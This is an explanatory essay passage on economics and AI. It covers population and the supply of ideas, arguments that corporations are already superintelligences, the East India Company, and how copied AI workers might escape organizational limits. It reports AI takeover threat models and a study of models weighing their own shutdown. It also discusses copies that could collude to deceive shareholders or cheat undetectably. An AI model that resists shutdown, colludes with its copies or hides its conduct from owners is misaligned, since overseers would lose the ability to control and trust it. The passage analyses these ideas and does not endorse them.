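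Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had much simpler tools than mainland Australians, and archaeologists have found that they had stopped making bone tools and eating fish several thousand years earlier. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have chosen to give up fishing because other foods, such as seals, provided more fat for the effort. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared the regions separated by those rising seas and noted that by 1500 their technology ranked in order of their size, from Eurasia and Africa down to Tasmania and Flinders Island, whose people had died out. But there were only five regions, and the largest also had the most plants and animals suitable for farming.

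Pacific islands allow a comparison of more similar societies. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, which gives an exponent of 0.3. Larger populations also tended to have more complicated tools. It is uncertain which caused the other, because better fishing tools can feed more people. Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers the harshness of the environment predicted the number and complexity of tools, while population size did not.

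Experiments can settle the direction of causation, at least for small groups. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then made their own over many rounds and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both items. But when Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes, each learning from one, two or four predecessors, the planes flew further over successive generations only if each person learned from one. People with more examples had better planes to copy but often failed to pick them out, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

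Too much contact can also reduce variety. Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of equal size a problem that required combining several discoveries. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the same successful approach. Partly connected groups kept using a wider range of approaches and reached complex solutions that the fully connected ones never found. This resembles the benefit of having many independent firms in one city.

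In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues, including Collard, challenged the theory behind this research. They argued that Henrich's model assumes people can find and copy the best expert in the population, but that people in many traditional societies learn mostly from their parents. If each person can learn from only ten others, adding thousands of strangers to the population makes little difference. Population size probably matters most where writing, trade or travel lets people learn from those they would otherwise never meet.

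### The number of researchers and the supply of ideas

Economists use a similar model for modern research. Let A be the stock of ideas, usually measured by how productive they make the economy, and L the number of researchers. The *research production function* is

dA/dt = θL^λ A^φ

where dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the equivalent of β for research at a given moment. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 1.68 times as many new ideas. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries help, as microscopes helped biologists. A negative φ means that the easiest discoveries are already gone.

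The usual reason for setting λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would find about 95 different ideas, 1,000 would find 632, and 2,000 would find 865. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers therefore implies a λ of about 0.45. Researchers who know what others are doing can avoid some of this duplication, and λ could even exceed 1 if they help one another enough.

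Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the results of adding researchers in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had then. Across the American economy, the number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had roughly halved. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. They also found declines in crop research and medicine.

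Duplication alone can't explain this. Dividing the research production function by A gives the growth rate, θL^λ A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, a 23-fold increase in researchers would have raised growth for any λ above zero, but growth fell. So φ must be well below 1, unless the measurements are misleading. They may be, since companies also spend research money on copying rivals or on new products that barely show up in productivity statistics. Thomas Philippon has also argued that productivity normally rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. By that standard, researchers' performance has still declined, but less steeply.

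For growth to stay constant while the number of researchers (L) increases, productivity (A) has to rise in proportion to L^(λ/(1−φ)). Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply an exponent of about 0.32, so permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually make the economy about 25% more productive than it would otherwise have been. That is a small return per researcher, but everyone can use a new idea at once. If the whole population doubled along with its researchers, and land and equipment kept pace, total output would eventually be about 2.5 times as large, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.32.

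A country can rarely keep such gains to itself. In the late eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of workers who knew how to build it. Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in Derbyshire, memorized the designs, sailed to New York in 1789 and soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

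## The argument that corporations are already superintelligences

Companies, armies and cities do things that no individual could, so some writers conclude that superintelligence is nothing new. If people have lived with it for centuries, perhaps they can live with an artificial kind too.

Grace gives a careful version of this argument, as an objection to the usual case for AI catastrophe. She restates that case with corporations in place of AI systems:

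1. Corporations pursue goals, because pursuing goals is economically useful.
2. Their goals are not humanity's. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and a company that aims only to maximize revenue might behave well until it has enough influence to harm society openly.
3. Systems that are far more capable than individuals and have bad goals will take control of the future. They might do this quickly, by inventing powerful technology, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

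The argument implies that corporations will probably destroy nearly everything people value. Hardly anyone believes that, so Grace says the argument "proves too much". Either one of its premises is false or it leaves something out.

Grace expects the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they are not clever or single-minded enough. She allows that this may be right, but says the original argument then has to include the difference. For example, if corporations are harmless because they are not clever enough, the third premise needs a threshold for how clever a system must be to take control. Anyone who predicts catastrophe would then need evidence that AI will reach that threshold. Grace still considers AI catastrophe a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

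### Hanson on slow improvement

The economist Robin Hanson uses corporations to argue that a sudden AI takeover is unlikely. "Any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts," he told Richard Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Firms can improve themselves, but they do it slowly, and none has outgrown the rest of the world. In the scenario Hanson doubts, one AI system improves far faster than all similar systems, and its goals change drastically along the way. He puts the chance that this ends the world below 1%, though he expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually. He also thinks firms show that superintelligent agents can have goals and still be "reasonably well aligned".

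Hanson says a fund that invested in the smartest companies would do no better than other funds. This is weak support for his argument, because it would be true even if intelligence were enormously valuable, since investors would already have bid up those companies' shares. Hanania objected that humans improve their way of life much faster than chimpanzees do, so a mind much smarter than ours might improve faster still. Hanson replied that some places and industries already have more intelligence than others without advancing much faster, but this only covers differences among humans.

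An older essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, also argues that many organizations already have superhuman intelligence and work to increase it. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser, then working on AI risk, who objected that a superhuman intelligence should match people at nearly every skill, whereas a company that is excellent at drilling for oil may be hopeless at composing music. He added that an organization's brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The essay answers that an oil company has no need to compose music, and that many organizations already own warehouses full of computers. The second answer gets stronger as companies hand more of their thinking to AI, but that shift also makes corporations a less independent test of whether AI is safe.

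### Corporations as the real danger

Other writers make the same comparison but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says this AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using their own insight. He worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent AI, which he thinks technology executives imagine as being like themselves.

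Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, he argues that a company must bring in revenue or go out of business, whatever it officially does. It can replace any employee, including the chief executive. If its products do not bring in enough money, it may try to change the laws. Stross's main example is the car industry, which lobbied for rules that favoured driving. He says the industry forms a system with oil companies and road builders that kills about 1.25 million people a year. Boing Boing (2017) notes that Stross shares Chiang's view that technology billionaires are projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers.

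Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) objects that a resemblance is no evidence that either thing is harmless or imaginary. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that does not show that nobody will build one. Alexander also points out that people such as Bostrom, at Oxford, were worried about AI before Silicon Valley was. Several of his readers replied that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism. Chiang may well be right about capitalism, and companies can be dangerous whether or not AI is.

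Chiang's argument also conflicts with Grace's, which depends on people having kept corporations under control. If Chiang and Stross are right that people have not done so, corporations are a reason to worry more about AI, especially since they are building most of it.

The economist Glen Weyl uses the comparison to advise on how to design AI. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, he counts corporations, markets, democracies and religious communities as superintelligences. Most writers on AI risk use the word much more narrowly.

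### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. The table simplifies his definitions and gives examples, mostly from AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk.

| Kind | Definition | How corporations compare |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does everything a human mind can do, but much faster | They fall short: no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute |
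| Collective | Combines many lesser minds and far outperforms anything that exists today across many fields | They come closest here: a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once |
| Quality | Is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer | They fall short: ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity |

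Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system that far outperforms everything that exists today. No existing corporation can meet this definition, because it would have to outperform itself. This conclusion follows from the wording of the definition and doesn't show how close a corporation can come to superintelligence.

A commenter on AISafety.info's article suggests that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary people might imitate a greater mind and so achieve speed or quality as well. Brains do something similar, since no single nerve cell understands physics. But about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while two colleagues rely mostly on speech, which conveys about 39 bits a second. That rate seems too low for a thousand physicists to think as a single mind.

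### Differences in ability

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter that humans can't stack into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, we should indeed give those corporations the right values. He therefore accepts the argument's logic and would worry about a superintelligent corporation, but denies that any exists.

Arbital's entry, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that adding people to a group helps enormously with designing an airliner but may hardly improve its strategy, and cites Kasparov's victory over a team of chess players from around the world. This seems too pessimistic about the forecasting that a company needs to choose a plan, because pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than those of most individuals. Yudkowsky grants that internal prediction markets can help, but says very few companies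 use them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. He knows of no comparable way to pool people's skill at choosing plans.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated a company that asks everybody for an idea and keeps the best one. As in any disjunctive task, the gains shrink quickly as more people are asked. If the quality of people's ideas has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of seven billion ideas would score only about 228 on average. Miles quotes smaller gains, which fit a standard deviation of about 10. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognize the best one.

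Miles illustrates the difficulty of recognizing good ideas with a move by AlphaGo, a Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A company playing Go would probably have rejected the move even if an employee had suggested it. Companies can avoid this problem when experiments are cheap. An online shop can show two designs to different customers and keep whichever sells more, even if nobody understands why it works. A rocket company can't test strange designs as cheaply, because each test uses up a rocket.

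Yudkowsky and Miles also emphasize speed. Miles compares a corporation to a parcel of computer disks, which can carry far more data than a slow internet connection but takes days to arrive. A large company can do an enormous amount of work in a year and still need weeks to answer a letter. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why even governments can sometimes react in time to control companies. Software could do large amounts of work and also respond quickly. Speed seems to be the most secure of the differences in ability, because companies cannot overcome it by hiring or reorganizing.

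Self-improvement is a less clear difference between corporations and superintelligences. Yudkowsky says a company cannot redesign its employees' brains, and that attempts to improve how it thinks tend to produce more bureaucracy. But companies do learn, and some large manufacturers seem to have kept their lead for a century partly by doing so. An AI developer that uses its models to build better models can also improve the minds of some of its workers, if the models count as workers. It still cannot redesign the brains of its human staff, but they may do a shrinking share of the thinking.

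These differences give Grace much of what she asks for. If the argument about AI were limited to systems that think much faster than people and are better at strategy than the best human, corporations would no longer be counterexamples. But a system could be slightly better than people in both respects and still be too weak to take over, so the argument would also need to include how large the advantage must be.

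### Differences in goals

The second premise fits corporations badly, because everyone in a corporation needs a habitable planet. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. (A "paperclip maximizer" is the standard imaginary example of an AI with a single worthless goal.) A company would also lose its customers, and therefore its revenue, if humans went extinct.

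Corporations' reliance on human employees protects people from extinction but not from serious harm. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Their products were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but the companies still found enough staff. Employees are most likely to resist when the harm falls on themselves or people they know.

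Corporations also pursue their goals inconsistently. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that would profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive. Most of the gain would go to shareholders, but whoever arranged the murder would risk prison. The agency costs that make large firms inefficient therefore also make them safer. A workforce that cared only about the company's success would waste less effort, but it would be less likely to refuse an order or call the police.

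AI systems may not be more single-minded than corporations. Yudkowsky compares corporations with a paperclip maximizer, which by definition pursues one goal without limit. Grace doubts that developers will build anything like that. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and she thinks buyers of AI may feel the same. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan carefully and study competitors without ever considering taking over the world. She also thinks AI systems might learn human values about as well as they have learned what human faces look like. If so, the difference in goals could be small.

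In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says economists' research on agency problems, where an agent's interests conflict with the employer's, does not suggest that smarter agents are harder to control. Intelligence does not appear in the formulas for a salesperson's best commission or for how much a biased expert can convey, which partly supports him. But both formulas assume that the employer knows what the agent might do. A much cleverer agent might find options the employer never considered, such as altering the sales figures, and the formulas don't cover that case.

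### Differences in rivals

The remaining differences Arbital lists concern a corporation's surroundings. Its rivals are also made up of people, whereas an AI might have no equals for a while. If one developer is two months ahead of the next and its AI starts doing research at 50 times human speed, the AI could do more than eight years' worth of thinking before the second developer catches up. Whether that would be decisive depends on how much of the work has to wait for experiments or new factories.

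Hanson expects AI systems to have rivals. He told Hanania that a single all-powerful AI might do terrible things to carry out an order, but that if there were a million AIs, each would have to avoid angering the rest. Whether he is right depends on how many strong AI systems will exist at once, which the history of corporations cannot settle.

Rivals that limit one another's power also do not necessarily protect third parties. In the nineteenth century, the European powers kept one another from dominating Europe while they conquered most of Africa. Many AI systems could similarly keep one another in check and still leave people with little power.

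### Governments and the East India Company

Grace's argument also depends on using corporations as the example. Governments are larger and more powerful, and they have done more harm. China's Great Leap Forward, a forced industrialization campaign, caused a famine that killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, and false alarms had more than once raised fears of an attack. The record of governments makes it harder to say that the world has coped easily with powerful organizations, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely, since no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

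Governments also stop companies from becoming comparably dangerous, for example by not letting them own nuclear weapons. The good behaviour of modern companies is therefore mostly evidence of how companies behave under supervision. The English East India Company is an example of a company under weaker supervision, because its government was months away by sea.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It was too weak to challenge a powerful state. It went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to apologize and pay a fine. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into competing states, and the company gradually became one of the stronger powers in India.

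The East India Company's great opportunity came in Bengal, one of India's richest regions. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the company's troops against some 50,000 under Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, at Plassey. Bengal's leading bankers, the Jagat Seths, had joined a plot to replace Siraj, and one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne. The company won easily, and Clive personally received £234,000. In 1764 it won a much harder battle at Buxar. The following year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which had about 20 million people and yielded £2 million to £3 million a year.

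The company could then use taxes to pay for soldiers and use them to win more territory. It had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750, 67,000 in 1778 and roughly 200,000 by 1803, an average increase of about 8% a year. Most of the soldiers were Indian. Indian bankers lent the company money because it usually repaid them, and many Indian rulers paid for its troops in exchange for protection. The ruler of Hyderabad helped it conquer Mysore in 1799. By 1818 it was the dominant power in India.

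Superior thinking played some part in the East India Company's conquests in India. The company drilled its infantry well and kept better accounts than many of its enemies, but Mysore and the Maratha states also trained modern armies, often with French officers. Its more lasting advantages were reliable money and rivals who seldom united against it. It also had help from the British state, including warships and regular soldiers. The historian William Dalrymple notes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that its head office had only 35 permanent staff a century after it was founded. The company's conquests are good evidence that a profit-seeking company can conquer a country without being much cleverer than its opponents, so they do little to show that pooling many minds leads to conquest.

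The East India Company's rule could be disastrous. The company kept collecting taxes in Bengal through the famine that followed the drought of 1769. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million.

Parliament gained control of the company slowly, mainly because the company ran short of money. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed an act regulating how the company governed. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a board of government ministers. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After a huge rebellion began among the company's Indian soldiers in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown, just over a century after Plassey.

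Parliament succeeded because the directors lived in London and depended on it for loans and for the renewal of their charter. The company's Indian subjects had no such power over the directors, and they gained none when company rule ended. The Crown kept the territory, and India became independent only in 1947.

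## Which organizational limits copied AI workers would escape

Many limits on human organizations exist because people take years to train, want different things and exchange only a few words a second. A company that uses AI can add a worker by starting another *AI instance*, a running copy of a model with its own task and context (the text and data it is working from). The argument that such a workforce would escape most of these limits is older than today's AI models, and early versions of it were about copies of human minds.

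### Emulations, teams of copies and automated firms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, programs that would mimic particular human brains closely enough to do those people's jobs. An employer could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, so that no copy worked while tired. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also teach a million copies by different methods and keep only those that learned best.

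These methods require emulations that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a *superorganism*. The group could test a saved state's loyalty thoroughly, copy it any number of times, and delete each copy before experience changed its values. In a competitive market, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a group outbid other emulations for hardware. It might also be readier to start a war. If a first strike destroyed the enemy but also killed 90% of the superorganism's members, a loss that would appal most people, it could replace them from saved copies.

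Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of emulations. Employers train one worker and make many copies. They usually copy whole teams together, so colleagues already know one another. Short-lived copies do most of the work, starting at the beginning of a working day and ending or retiring by its close. Firms are larger and better managed than today's, but they still have office politics. Copies of the same person form a clan, and firms have to stop clans from favouring their own members and forming coalitions to lobby.

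The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to AI models in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he was only 25% sure that his account was roughly right. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a team that works well together, and put a copy of its chief executive in every management post. It could merge what the copies learn into a central model, and train smaller, specialized models to imitate that model for narrower jobs. It could also scale up any role by buying more computing power, and Patel suggested that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive. A successful firm could copy itself into new industries, which would allow firms to evolve.

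Patel takes the last step from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best company of fifty years ago has not copied itself into every market. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a company cannot replicate what makes it good because it is made up of particular people. A new division may turn out nothing like its parent. In contrast, every copy of a program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, plays equally well.

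The Indian weaving firms fit Gwern's argument, since their better practices seldom spread to other firms. Retail chains fit it less well. They open thousands of similar shops, so people can evidently reproduce an organization when its work is simple enough. Copying a firm also helps less if the firm owes its size mainly to luck, because even a perfect copy would have the same methods and no particular reason to succeed.

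### The limits one by one

The table gives the likely effect of copying on each limit when nothing else about the workers changes.

| Limit | Effect of copying | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | Nearly removes it | Every copy needs hardware |
| Conflicting interests | Reduces it | Copies may have different aims from each other or from their owners |
| Loss through layers | Reduces it | Summaries leave things out |
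| Communication bandwidth | Reduces it | Each instance can take in only so much |
| Serial steps | Leaves it | Experiments and building take time |
| Correlated error | Worsens it | Copies share blind spots |
| Dispersed knowledge | Reduces it | Rare cases, and people who slant their reports |
| Market depth | Leaves it | Extra trading or output still moves prices |
| Rivals | Leaves it | Rivals can make copies too |

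The clearest gain is in training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and runs as a million copies, training costs $1,000 per copy, so a developer can afford to teach the model far more than an employer could teach one person. Copies of the best available worker can also fill every post, whereas an employer who finds an exceptional person can fill only one post with her. A firm can copy an instance that has already read everything about a project, so newcomers to a late project would arrive fully briefed. That would remove one cause of Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

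Copying could also reduce control loss. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication" between copies, because they could exchange their internal numerical states instead of sentences. In Williamson's model, if 99% of a superior's intent survived each step instead of 90%, the useful share of the work in a firm of Walmart's size would rise from 48% to 93%. Hanson adds that managers could run faster than other workers and so supervise more of them. With 100 subordinates per manager, the firm would need about three steps instead of seven.

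Even so, a central model could not take in everything. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that models in 2025 could consider up to a couple of thousand pages at once. A million instances each writing one page a day would produce about 500 times that much daily. The central model could look up individual pages, but it would have to know which ones mattered, so other instances would need to write summaries. Patel allows that short messages may be useful anyway, because writing them forces the sender to work out what is important. A developer can also avoid some communication by building one larger mind instead of running many small ones. Arbital counts this as a basic difference from a corporation, which can only hire more people and have them talk to each other.

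Copied AI workers would still be limited by steps that must happen in order. Suppose a project needs 80 weeks of thinking that can be divided perfectly among copies, 10 weeks of thinking that must be done in order, and 10 weeks of waiting for experiments. One instance working at human speed would take 100 weeks, and an unlimited number of copies would take 20. If the copies also ran 50 times as fast, the project would take 10.2 weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments.

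Copying AI workers would make correlated error worse. By the formula for effective team size, a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent judges. Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that when many firms use the same agent, its mistakes may not cancel out across the economy. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

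Copies may also be poor at checking each other's work. Suppose a worker makes a serious mistake in 5% of documents. If an independent reviewer misses 10% of these mistakes, 0.5% of all documents still contain one after review. If the reviewer is a copy that shares the worker's blind spots and misses 80%, the figure is 4%. A firm could use reviewers from another developer, but it would lose some of the advantages of copying. Merging everything the copies learn may reduce variety further, as constant contact did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

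When every worker has to succeed, shared errors do less harm than independent ones. A thousand workers who each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed 99% of the time if they always fail together, but almost never if they fail independently.

### Local knowledge, markets and rivals

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument about local knowledge, because it turns more of what people know into data that a firm can move, and lets a head office process more of it. In their model, a head office can coordinate only K of its N local branches. Coordination multiplies the value of a branch manager's effort by g, and u is the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without head office. Once local knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to be better than local ownership if

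g > (N/K)(1 + u(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 similar cafés with u = 0.2, if head office can coordinate 50 of them, central ownership is sure to be better when g is above 2.4. If AI lets head office coordinate all 100, that threshold falls to 1.2.

The biscuit chain Mrs. Fields worked somewhat like this in the 1980s, when head office used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make firms larger, but they note that AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, and that a local decision-maker can react faster than a distant one. Better processing also would not have reduced the Ahlström factory staff's incentive to slant their figures.

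Copying a firm's best trader does not deepen the market, and copying workers can drive down wages. If an emulation earns $50 an hour on hardware that rents for $1 an hour, owners will make more copies until competition pushes the wage close to $1. Shulman points out that a superorganism with sole control of a better emulation could limit the number of copies to keep its profits high, much as Medallion's owners limit the size of their fund.

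Rivals can copy AI workers too, so two companies that rent the same model have equally able workers. A thief who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, gets the skills of the whole workforce at once. Patel expects firms to depend more on intellectual property and industry data, because their workers will no longer differ in ability. Copying is therefore most likely to make a developer dominant if it has a much better model than its rivals or far more hardware.

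### Same weights, different goals

Instances with the same weights can work towards different goals, although Patel thinks that a firm staffed by copies of its chief executive would have no conflicts of interest among its workers. If two companies in a dispute rent the same model, each instance will negotiate for its own client. Within one firm, an instance told to cut costs may obstruct one told to improve quality, as happens between human departments. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, notes that one set of weights can produce quite different characters depending on its instructions.

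Some goals refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that both aim to cure malaria can work together, but if each aims to keep itself running, they will compete for the last free processor even though their goals are worded the same way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) warns that a group of instances may have identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture.

Shulman argues that even selfish emulations would have reason to fix this problem. Suppose an emulation, A, will soon split into B and C, and cares equally about both. A's wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other, so A has reason to adopt that attitude before the split. This requires that either the emulation or its employer be able to change the emulation's values.

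*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested how current models treat copies of themselves. In its simulation, each instance had a balance of credits and paid 10 per round for upkeep. If the balance fell below zero, the instance shut down permanently. The tested model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to a partner, and the researchers varied what they told the model about that partner.

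GPT Sol 5.6 usually accepted its own shutdown if a partner described as its "continuation" would get 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical and both said that the partner had a copy of its entire context. It valued credits for a model with different weights but similar goals as highly as its own credits. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, whether or not they shared weights, but was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare credits on video games.

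The researchers also told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and score the average number of credits. Fable then favoured its own copies, while GPT Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, became more selfish. Perrault and Wilder stress that small changes in framing can greatly change the models' behaviour, so the results are a weak guide to how the models would behave at work. The results are still evidence against assuming that a model will treat anything with its weights as itself.

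Shulman's safeguard of deleting copies before their values drift also stops them from building on what they learn. Hanson argues in a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that copies adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge, and that a single version good at the average job may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Employers may have to choose between loyal copies and experienced ones. AI instances can leave written notes for their successors, which would save some of the experience but might also pass on some of the drift.

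Hanson also doubts that shared values would achieve much on a large scale. People are often strongly loyal to their teams and firms but less loyal to their nations, and people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly. He thinks contracts and property rights would give emulations most of the gains Shulman describes.

### Computing costs, outside tests and owners

A large workforce of AI copies would need a lot of hardware, even though one extra copy of a great engineer might cost pennies, as Patel says. The workforce's cost grows with the number of copies, while its output may grow more slowly. If output scales as the number of copies to the power of 0.7, doubling output takes about 2.7 times as many copies. So even a firm that can hire without limit can reach a point where the next copy costs more than it brings in.

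Automated firms would also need a way to find out whether their plans were working. Gwern distinguishes planning inside a firm, which is fast but may be badly mistaken, from the slower test of profit and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy doesn't show which of a million decisions was wrong, but planners cannot dispute that the firm failed. Patel grants that an automated firm would need such a test, and gives this as a reason one firm might not take over the whole economy. A firm could simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one, but simulations that shared its mistaken assumptions would all mislead it in the same way. A company with no competitors or outside suppliers would have little else to compare itself with.

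Patel also worries about the firm's owners, because AI managers would know everything that happens in the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Removing conflicts among the workers could worsen the conflict between managers and shareholders. A human executive who wants to deceive shareholders has to fear that a colleague will report it, but copies that shared the same bad aim might all keep quiet. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* similarly argues that models with a shared training history may have similar harmful goals and find it easier to coordinate. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might cheat in ways that people cannot detect. Shareholders could hire a different AI to audit the managers, but they would have to trust the auditor.

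Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. They expect its AI managers to audit and test the instances below them, and to give important powers only to those that share their goals. Companies that did this badly would lose money and eventually fail. If they are right, automated firms would still have some agency costs, and AIs would do much of the supervising.

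### Why cheaper transactions need not produce one giant firm

Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem *intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". They describe a model in which, as organizational costs fall, many specialized firms abruptly give way to a few large ones that operate across many industries. AI managers who were copies of one another and cared only about joint profit could merge their firms without the broken promises that Williamson described.

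However, AI could also lower the other cost in Coase's comparison, the cost of using the market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents may soon find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent can bargain with a hundred suppliers at once, for as long as needed. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers bought the whole bundle because fitting separate parts together was too much trouble, but an agent can now do that for them.

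A simple formula from Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, shows how the two effects compete. If doing a kind of work in-house costs F a year plus c per job, and an outside supplier charges p per job, a company should do the work itself once it has at least

F/(p − c)

jobs a year, provided that p is higher than c. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts a year to review. An in-house team costs $150,000 plus $300 per contract, and a law firm charges $500. The threshold is 750, so the company uses its own team. AI then cuts the team's costs to $100,000 plus $200 per contract and the law firm's price to $250. The threshold rises to 2,000, and the company should now send the work out, although its own team has become a third cheaper.

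Easier transactions can also cause problems in markets. Shahidi and colleagues note that when agents make it easy to apply for jobs, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. The best agents may also be expensive if their performance depends on how much computing power they use. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI may make efficient firms smaller, but that the cost of switching away from systems that hold a company's records will keep some activities together.

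Early evidence from American legal services does not clearly show companies moving work in-house. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, found that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. But individuals did start doing more of their own legal work. In fiscal 2025, 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. The share had previously stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. The employment figures could miss part of a shift in-house, because a legal department with better software can take on more work without hiring more lawyers.

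## Experiments with teams of AI agents

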